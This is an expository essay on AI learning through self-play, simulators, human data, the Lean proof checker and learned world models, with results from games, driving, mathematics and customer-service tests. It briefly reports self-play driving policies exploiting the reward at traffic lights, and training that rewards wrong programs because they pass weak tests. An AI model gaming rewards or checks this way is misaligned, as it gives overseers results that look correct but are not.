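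On square boards the winning strategy is simple. The first player removes everything except the top row and the left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The AlphaZero-style programs found a correct move on every winning turn in the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 games that Kong and colleagues examined. No such shortcut works on 9 × 10 or 10 × 11 boards, where the programs matched the solver 61 and 47 per cent of the time respectively and played no perfect games. Showing the network the last few boards as well as the current one did not help, so missing input information is unlikely to have caused the errors.

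### Which positions self-play visits

A program that always played its highest-rated move would repeat the same game, so designers add randomness. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero chose each move with a probability proportional to how often its search had visited it. It also added noise to the search's move probabilities throughout the game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program that samples every move in training, which makes its games look highly random. QZero still learned standard openings, tactics and endgames from those games.

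Even with randomness, some positions come up far more often than others in training. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in Connect Four and Pentago training games. The thousandth most common position came up very roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one. Random play gives a similar pattern, because all games share the same start and then branch out.

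They then measured how accurately the Connect Four networks evaluated each position. The networks were most accurate on common positions, although these come early in the game and take a conventional solver longest to work out. Accuracy depended more on how often a position had come up in training than on how hard it was to solve.

This can make larger networks play worse. In Oware, a game of capturing seeds, and in checkers, pieces disappear as play goes on, and many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played both games worse. The largest Oware network at first improved at judging openings, then got worse at them while it continued to improve at endings. Neumann and Gros suspect that the labels for openings keep shifting as the program's play changes, while those for endings stay fixed. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for checkers.

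Kong and colleagues tried adding the solver's best moves to the training targets. The solver works only from the rules, so this too uses computing on known facts. In Connect Four, it raised the program's share of best moves to 85 per cent, but the program still played no perfect games. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the program then played all 60 games perfectly, but when the researchers made random moves first, it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions. Perfect play may never reach such positions, so the program may have had little practice on them. On the 9 × 10 board, by contrast, it found a winning move in all 34 sampled positions but played only 34 of 60 games perfectly, so uneven practice is probably not the only cause of its mistakes.

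## Experiments where the rules are known but the other players are not

AlphaZero did not need human opponents, because it could play against a copy of itself. Researchers have tried the same approach in games and traffic where players must also cooperate. They again had the exact rules, starting state and scoring, and the only thing they did not know was how the other people would behave.

### Why a chess program can ignore its opponent's habits

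Chess is a two-player *zero-sum* game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average result when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, which may include random choices. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=\min_y\max_x u(x,y)=v$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Since both sides equal *v*, the first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the second has one that concedes at most *v* on average. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0, and a player who picks each option with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent.

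A program can work out such a strategy from the rules alone, so a player who only wants to avoid losing on average doesn't need to watch the opponent. Watching can still help a player win more often. Against somebody who always plays rock, the equal mix only breaks even on average, while paper wins every time. If two programs are trained separately, and one earns at least *v* on average while the other concedes at most *v*, their average result is exactly *v*, even if each has several such strategies to choose from.

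### Left or right

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. If the other driver keeps left with probability *q*, keeping left earns *q* on average and keeping right earns 1 − *q*. A self-play program that starts with a probability of keeping left slightly above one half will therefore learn to keep left every time, while another run of the same program may learn to keep right. In that case, a driver from one run always scores 0 when paired with a driver from the other, even though each scores 1 with copies of itself.

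Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that neither driver can gain by changing sides alone. But choosing either side doesn't guarantee a driver 1 point against a stranger. The best a driver can guarantee is half a point on average, by tossing a coin. An exact simulator of cars and roads would show that left and right are equally good, but more computing would not reveal which kind of country the driver is in. If both kinds are equally likely, looking at the local traffic raises the driver's average score from half a point to 1.

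With ten independent conventions of this kind, two separately trained programs agree on all of them about once in a thousand pairings, but ten well-chosen yes/no observations would be enough to learn all ten. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to talk only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with infinite computing and memory.

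### Two cooks in a small kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as often as they can in the time allowed. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

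The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the games, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that network as its partner. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for people in the first tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the second network they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play.

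Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation network scored higher with people than the self-play agents did in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would move in only one direction. When a person came the other way, they kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while their partner was filling the other.

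Human data gave a smaller advantage with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Observing a partner was still necessary, but the humans did it during the game.

Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that the imitation network helped only because it behaved more erratically, giving the agent more varied practice. They doubt this because agents trained within a varied population failed in much the same way. Later work provides more evidence that varied practice helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that follow many conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, the agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner did.

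But the practice partners have to cover the preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied set of self-play partners added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Its practice partners had all been trained to score points, and none of them preferred tomatoes.

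### Conventions in a card game

Some coordination problems have an answer that strangers can reach by thinking. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Two strangers who each pick among those nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They score 0.9 if they both pull the odd lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

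*Other-Play* trains a program to find such answers. It uses self-play, but in every practice game the program randomly swaps the partner's labels in ways that leave the rules unchanged. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels then stops working, so the program has to find one that doesn't depend on them.

Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game. For each method, they trained 12 agents and measured how well each agent played with itself and with the other 11. They also trained some agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

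| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are nearly identical, so nobody could have found the problem by watching the agents play with copies of themselves. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to signal that its first card should be discarded, and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

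Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so a high score with similar programs does not guarantee a high score with people. The Other-Play agent also did worse with people than with agents trained the same way. Even Other-Play can't settle which side of the road to drive on, because swapping left and right leaves that game unchanged too, so every strategy averages half a point under Other-Play.

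### Diplomacy with and without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and an attack usually needs support from another unit, often a rival's. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. The game is still zero-sum, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so von Neumann's guarantee no longer holds.

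Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, where the guarantee does hold. DORA beat top human players there, with an average score of 78 per cent over 26 games after a correction for luck. (It had not reached the equilibrium, however. An opponent trained only to beat DORA won about 90 per cent of the time.)

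In the seven-player game, equally good players average one seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. When DORA was trained in two separate runs, a single agent from one run scored 7.5 or 3.2 per cent among six from the other. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions, and DORA played poorly with unfamiliar agents in general, not only with those built from human games.

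The 2022 paper repaired this by tying self-play to human data. Its agents, called Diplodocus, start from a network τ that imitates people. Each player in training then maximises

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and the second term is a penalty that grows as the player's policy $\pi_i$ moves away from human play. After many rounds of calculation, the probability of an action becomes proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where *Q* is its expected score. Suppose people choose plan A nine times in ten and plan B otherwise, and B is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, a player chooses B 23 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.01, it practically always does. Diplodocus-High trained with a mixture of these two types, so it practised against players who were roughly human but seldom made bad mistakes. In real games it used a low λ itself.

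In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, 62 people played against four agents. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first with an average score of 27 per cent, and DORA ranked 32nd with 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus-High is better than the best humans. DORA's score is close to an equal share among seven players, so what it had learned on its own was still of some use against people.

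Starting from a network that imitated human play was not enough without the penalty. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained that network further by ordinary self-play, more computing made the agent worse at predicting the moves of the people it would have to play with.

### A driver that never watched people drive

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found that a car trained by self-play did not do badly in human traffic, as the earlier results would suggest it should. They trained it in GIGAFLOW, Apple's fast traffic simulator, where one small network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, that costs under $8,000.

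The policy then beat specialised programs on three driving benchmarks without practising on any of them. Two of these, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes recorded from real traffic. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were collisions it caused and could have avoided. In the rest, either the scene began with the policy's car already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian, or a simulated car did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into it.

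The benchmarks are a weaker test of dealing with people than they seem. The recordings supply the starting positions, and in Waymax also the paths, but a formula sets the other cars' speed based on the gap to the car in front. Each scene lasts 8 to 14 seconds. The policy's best-known safety figure, 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from traffic in which every other road user was a copy of the policy, set to drive safely.

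Still, it coped with traffic that it had not trained on. The simulator's designers had supplied much of what a learner would otherwise get from watching drivers:

| What watching drivers would show | What GIGAFLOW had instead |
|---|---|
| Which side to drive on | Maps with lane directions, and a reward for following them |
| That drivers stop at red lights | A penalty for crossing the stop line on red |
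| How patient or aggressive drivers are | Random reward weights for each agent, hidden from the others |
| What mistakes drivers make | Some agents that at times could not see other vehicles, and some that braked sharply for no reason |

The training maps included mirror images, so the policy learned to drive on either side of the road and to use the map to determine which side was correct. It never had to drive without that information.

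The designers did not need to know how patient or error-prone people really are. They made the range of both very wide, and a driver who keeps a safe distance is fairly safe from both timid and reckless neighbours. This resembles the guarantee in zero-sum games, where one strategy is good enough against everybody. However, a driver cannot compromise in the same way between left and right.

The range also has gaps. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists use the same equations of motion as its cars. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a real city's map but did not match GIGAFLOW's results. Their policies exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play will not produce a traffic rule that protects nobody in the simulator unless the rule is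 written into the reward.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Recordings of human drivers can replace much of that design work. GIGAFLOW's reward had nine separately tuned terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, then added a penalty for departing from a model that imitates human drivers, much as in Diplodocus. All their self-play policies practised for about 63 simulated years. In the test, all the other road users repeated recorded human journeys.

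| Training | Human driving data | Collisions the policy caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut these collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much brought no further improvement. This is consistent with the view that self-play can teach steering, braking and planning, leaving only a fairly short list of habits to learn from people. Even the self-play policy without driving data started from recorded positions and destinations, so it still relied on some observation. The recorded road users also could not react, so the test does not show what happens when a human driver and the policy each wait for the other. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large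 model of human driving for the same purpose, but the 30-minute result suggests that a much smaller one may be enough.

### Language models in place of customers

Many developers test customer-service AI agents with a language model that plays the customer, instead of with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of these simulated users with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulated users made the tasks easier, so the agents succeeded more often with them. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people complained when they had reason to. The benchmark's automatic scores were unrelated to how people rated the service.

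*Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions on the same tasks, and concluded that such users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. Unlike DORA's partners, these models were trained on a great deal of human writing and use our language and most of our conventions. But probably little of that writing shows how people deal with a support agent that keeps misunderstanding them, and later training to be helpful may make the models more patient than real customers.

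Running more simulated conversations would only measure the agent's success with patient customers more precisely. The driving experiments suggest keeping the simulated users' behavior close to that in a small set of recorded conversations. But people's requests vary far more than nine-second traffic scenes do, so 30 minutes of recordings would hardly be enough.

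## Mathematics and programming: problems with an automatic checker

A program can check a mathematical proof without any observation of how people behave, because a proof is correct if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program that automatically decides whether an answer is right is called a *checker*. Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language in which they write both statements and proofs as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and says its appeal is that it saves people from repeatedly checking the same long arguments by hand.

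### Proof as a game for one player

Lean shows the player a list of known facts and a goal. The player types a move, called a *tactic*, and Lean applies it and shows what is left to prove. Suppose the goal is to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. One tactic replaces the odd number with 2*k* + 1. With another, the player proposes writing the square as 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, and a third does the algebra to confirm this. No goals remain, so the player has won. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof from the axioms up.

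Of the four ingredients of a complete simulator, Lean supplies the rules of change and the scoring, and there are no other agents. The starting state is harder to supply than in Go, where every game begins from the same empty board, because each theorem is a different starting state that somebody has to write down.

The game is also harder to search than Go. A player can type any text as a tactic, and even with only 50 sensible choices at each step, a 20-step proof is one of about 10^34 possible sequences. The game can continue indefinitely, so a search that runs out of time does not show whether the statement is true or false. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, cannot be proved or disproved from the usual axioms.

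### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to this game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion weights that reads the current facts and goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so it did not start from random play.

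AlphaProof next needed problems to practise on. Experts translated about 2,500 into Lean by hand, and a version of Google's language model Gemini learned from these to translate the rest. It turned roughly a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, making several attempts at each problem. On a sample of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its first translation was correct 60 per cent of the time. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Unlike errors in a physics simulator, from which a program learns false physics, translation errors only change which true mathematics AlphaProof practises.

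For each attempt, the program randomly chooses whether to prove or disprove the statement. It searches much as AlphaZero does, except that it never commits to a move, since it can resume from any earlier state. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest. The score depends on the longest branch, so two parts that take 3 and 7 tactics count as 7 rather than 10, which encourages even splits.

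The network trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, learning to predict each tactic and the number of steps left. A scheduler favours new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Hubert and colleagues set the first search at 250 simulations and increased the number by 17 per cent after each failure, up to 16,000. This main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), while translating the problems took about 100,000.

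If a problem resists ordinary search, AlphaProof trains again on variants of it. Gemini writes special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and ends up with hundreds of thousands of statements around a single target. The program practises on these and keeps returning to the original. The share of problems solved rose as follows:

| Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam, an undergraduate competition |
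|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the first. On the IMO problems, the gain averages about 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of practice on variants of the problem. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored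 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Both of the unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In the largest runs on past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 76 per cent in number theory and 73 per cent in algebra but only 20 per cent in combinatorics, although Lean's rules and scoring were the same for all three. The translator also did worse in combinatorics, translating a third of the problems correctly, compared with 81 per cent in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on, or its search may be poorly suited to the subject.

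### Checked answers and self-set problems

Most language models write ordinary text, and their developers train them on problems with a known final answer or a set of software tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common method then scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

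Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, those two score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. AlphaProof's scheduler favours problems that the system solves only some of the time for the same reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in 2025, without using worked solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent.

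Checking only the final answer does not test the reasoning, and a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Formal proof avoids this problem. It can also give more feedback than a pass or a fail. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system called ProofNet++ that sends the proof checker's error messages back to the model so it can correct itself.

Someone still has to supply the problems, and in *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had the model write its own. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code checks the answer. For setting a task, the model receives a reward of 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always fails or always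 succeeds. A task that it solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875. A model with 7 billion weights gained about 15 percentage points on average on mathematics tests, though it practised only on code.

The "zero" in the title refers only to practice problems. The model had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code before it set its first task. AlphaProof depended even more visibly on people, who supplied Mathlib's definitions, the million problems and 791 examples of how to vary a problem. Throughout the main stage, a tenth of its training examples came from human proofs. AlphaZero needed no such human material. A checker can mark the work in place of a person, but the concepts and most of the questions in these experiments came from human text.

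### The results of late 2026

Competition problems are built to have short solutions, and for some time it was unclear whether the approach would work on research problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a program might have found by trying many cases.

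The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the formal mathematics blog Xena, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some unformalised results "could have issues".

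Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so they are much weaker at a typical moment than at their peak. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The proof dates from 18 October and its Lean version from the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October.

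OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also reported a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof means that exponential search is avoidable in some problems where almost everybody thought it was not. It does not shorten the search along the path with 40 forks, because there the program cannot read any description of where the prize is.

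### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the result. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true and trivial to prove, because no such primes exist. A long formal statement can hide a contradiction of this kind among its assumptions.

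The work of ruling this out varies greatly. In October OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. As Leech and colleagues note, the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can read it in minutes. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the list of building blocks for all finite symmetries. The meaning of that formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is the proof, because if a group were missing from the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. This reasoning is weaker for an extra entry, because the theorem could still be true.

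Lean code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the main result. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. In December, OpenAI posted papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one space has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many such spaces exist, a broader result than the one the article says Lean accepted.

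Checking sometimes takes a lot of computing. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept a false proof. More computing and better code can deal with both problems, but someone who understands the mathematics has to check that the formal statement matches what was meant.

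### Tests that pass wrong programs

Software tests are much weaker checkers than Lean. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 2100. Adding more tests improves reliability only slowly. A program that fails on one input in a thousand still passes 100 random tests about 90 per cent of the time.

Training makes the weakness worse because it rewards every attempt that passes the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts at a hard task are right and another 5 per cent are wrong but pass. Then five of every six rewarded attempts are wrong, and the model learns mainly from those. A program that plans with a faulty simulator has the same problem.

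Developers can write a formal specification and require a proof that the program meets it. The proof covers cases that tests miss, but the specification can be wrong, just as a theorem statement can. A proof that an online shop always charges the listed price doesn't help if the owner wanted a discount for returning customers.

### Which questions to ask

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the result is important. It accepts a proof that 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652 as readily as a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. *Absolute Zero*'s reward for setting problems depends on how hard they are for the model, which is a poor guide to whether the answers matter. Hubert and colleagues list mathematical taste and building new theories as open problems, since competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts and research keeps adding to it.

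The October results weaken any claim that programs cannot do research, although people had posed the problems. It is also unsettled what to do with the answers. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proof but warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. A library of correct but badly chosen definitions would pass every check, and later mathematicians would have to work around it.

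### Does the simulator explain the slower professions?

AI has changed mathematics and programming quickly, and law, sales and architecture much less. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes the difference to the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used in the real world. A model can practise proofs and programs in an environment that behaves just like the real one. Most office work involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well, so companies have to collect real experience, which is slow and expensive. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

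The fields that moved fast fit this account, but exact rules may not be the reason for their speed, because these fields have other advantages, such as a huge public supply of mathematical text and code. Courts and legislatures have also published vast amounts of text, yet law has changed more slowly than programming. This favours Lee, although much of what lawyers learn from is in private drafts and conversations with clients.

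Another possible cause is the developers' own interest in coding tools. AI companies employ programmers, who notice at once when a coding tool fails and gain most when it improves. This is hard to separate from Lee's explanation, because developers also have reason to start with fields where answers are easy to check. A fair test of the two explanations would be for a company to spend as much on a field without an automatic checker as others have spent on code.

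Licensing, liability and habit could also slow the automation of a profession, even if the models were already good enough. Lee points out that coding agents have transformed programming without the mass unemployment many people expected. The gap in writing code is too small to explain this directly. Perhaps the remaining work involves other people, as Lee would expect, or perhaps people want more software when it is cheaper. His argument is more convincing about which skills models acquire than about how fast jobs disappear.

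The trials with simulated customers support his mechanism, since agents did better with them than with real customers. But the driving experiments suggest that "almost impossible to simulate" is too strong for some kinds of human behaviour, because using 30 minutes of recordings removed most of the avoidable collisions. AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics shows that progress can be uneven within one subject, even with a perfect checker.

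Lee's account also leaves out facts specific to a single case. Even a model that negotiates superbly against simulated clients lacks information such as the lowest price a particular seller will accept.

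## Experiments with models of the world learned from data

A program learns a world model from recordings, so a policy that practises inside the model still depends on observation. This practice may let the policy learn more from each recording.

### Act, record, practise, act again

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out the basic loop around 1990 and called it Dyna:

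1. Act in the real world and note the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. Use this experience to improve the estimate of what the action is worth.
3. Add it to the model, which in the simplest version is a table of what followed each action in each state.
4. Pick *n* earlier states and actions at random, look up in the model what followed, and improve their estimates too.
5. Act again.

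Steps 2 and 4 use the same rule:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *Q* is the estimated worth of an action, *r* the reward, *s′* the next state, γ the discount factor and α the size of the correction.

Suppose the only reward in a maze is at the exit. Without the practice updates in step 4, the first successful trip teaches the program only that the last move was good, and later trips slowly extend this knowledge back from the exit. With them, the program can work out the value of squares far from the exit before it sets off again. In an example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a program without practice needs about 25 trips to find a nearly shortest route. With five practice updates per real step it needs about five trips, and with 50 it needs about three. The extra 45 updates save only about two trips because by then the program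 has little left to learn from its table.

The same textbook describes an experiment in which the maze changes halfway through. If a wall blocks the usual route, the program walks into it, records the failure and eventually finds another way. If a shortcut opens instead, the program never finds it, because its table still shows a wall there and practice keeps reinforcing the old route. The loop corrects errors that make an action look too good, because the policy then tries the action, but it may never correct errors that make an action look too bad. Sutton's remedy was a bonus for actions that the program had not tried for a long time, which leads it to try them again.

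### From mazes to Minecraft

A table cannot hold camera images, so later designs use neural networks as models. These designs differ mainly in what the network predicts and how far ahead a policy relies on its predictions.

MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2019, runs its learned model for only a few steps at a time, starting from states the agent really visited, and trains the policy on the results. These short rollouts from real states limit the growth of errors that the simulation lemma describes. MBPO also trains several networks on the same data and switches between them at random, so the policy cannot rely for long on the mistakes of one.

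DeepMind's MuZero, also from 2019, predicts only what its search needs. One network turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and the probability of each move, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. Training runs the model *K* = 5 steps ahead along a recorded game and reduces

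$$l=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^r(u_k,r_k)+\ell^v(z_k,v_k)+\ell^p(\pi_k,p_k)\big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The targets are the actual reward *u*, the later result *z* and the search's move shares π. No term compares a predicted picture with a real one, so the model can ignore anything that affects neither rewards nor good moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search. It still played its training games on an exact simulator, which applied the moves and announced the winner.

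EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero to learn from far less play. Its main addition was a second source of feedback, the difference between the hidden state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next real frame. The model can therefore learn from every frame, even when there is no reward.

The Dreamer systems, developed in work led by Danijar Hafner, compress images into a hidden state with a deterministic and a random part, then train the policy entirely on sequences predicted by the learned model. Wang, Deng and colleagues' 2026 survey of 200 works, *From Generation to Simulation*, reports that the third version trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. DayDreamer applied the method to real robots. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned Minecraft from recordings of human players, without playing the game during training.

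| System | Experience used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 300,000 steps of a simulated four-legged walker | Matched a leading method without a model that had 3 million steps |
| MuZero | 20 billion frames per Atari game, over ten years of play | Median score about 20 times a human tester's |
| MuZero with repeated use of old games | 200 million frames per game, about 39 days | Median about 7 times |
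| EfficientZero | Two hours per game, on 26 games | Median 1.09 times |
| DayDreamer | One hour on a real four-legged robot | Learned to roll over, stand up and walk |
| DreamerV3 | Up to 100 million steps of Minecraft, about 58 days | Found diamonds without human examples |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | Found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of games |

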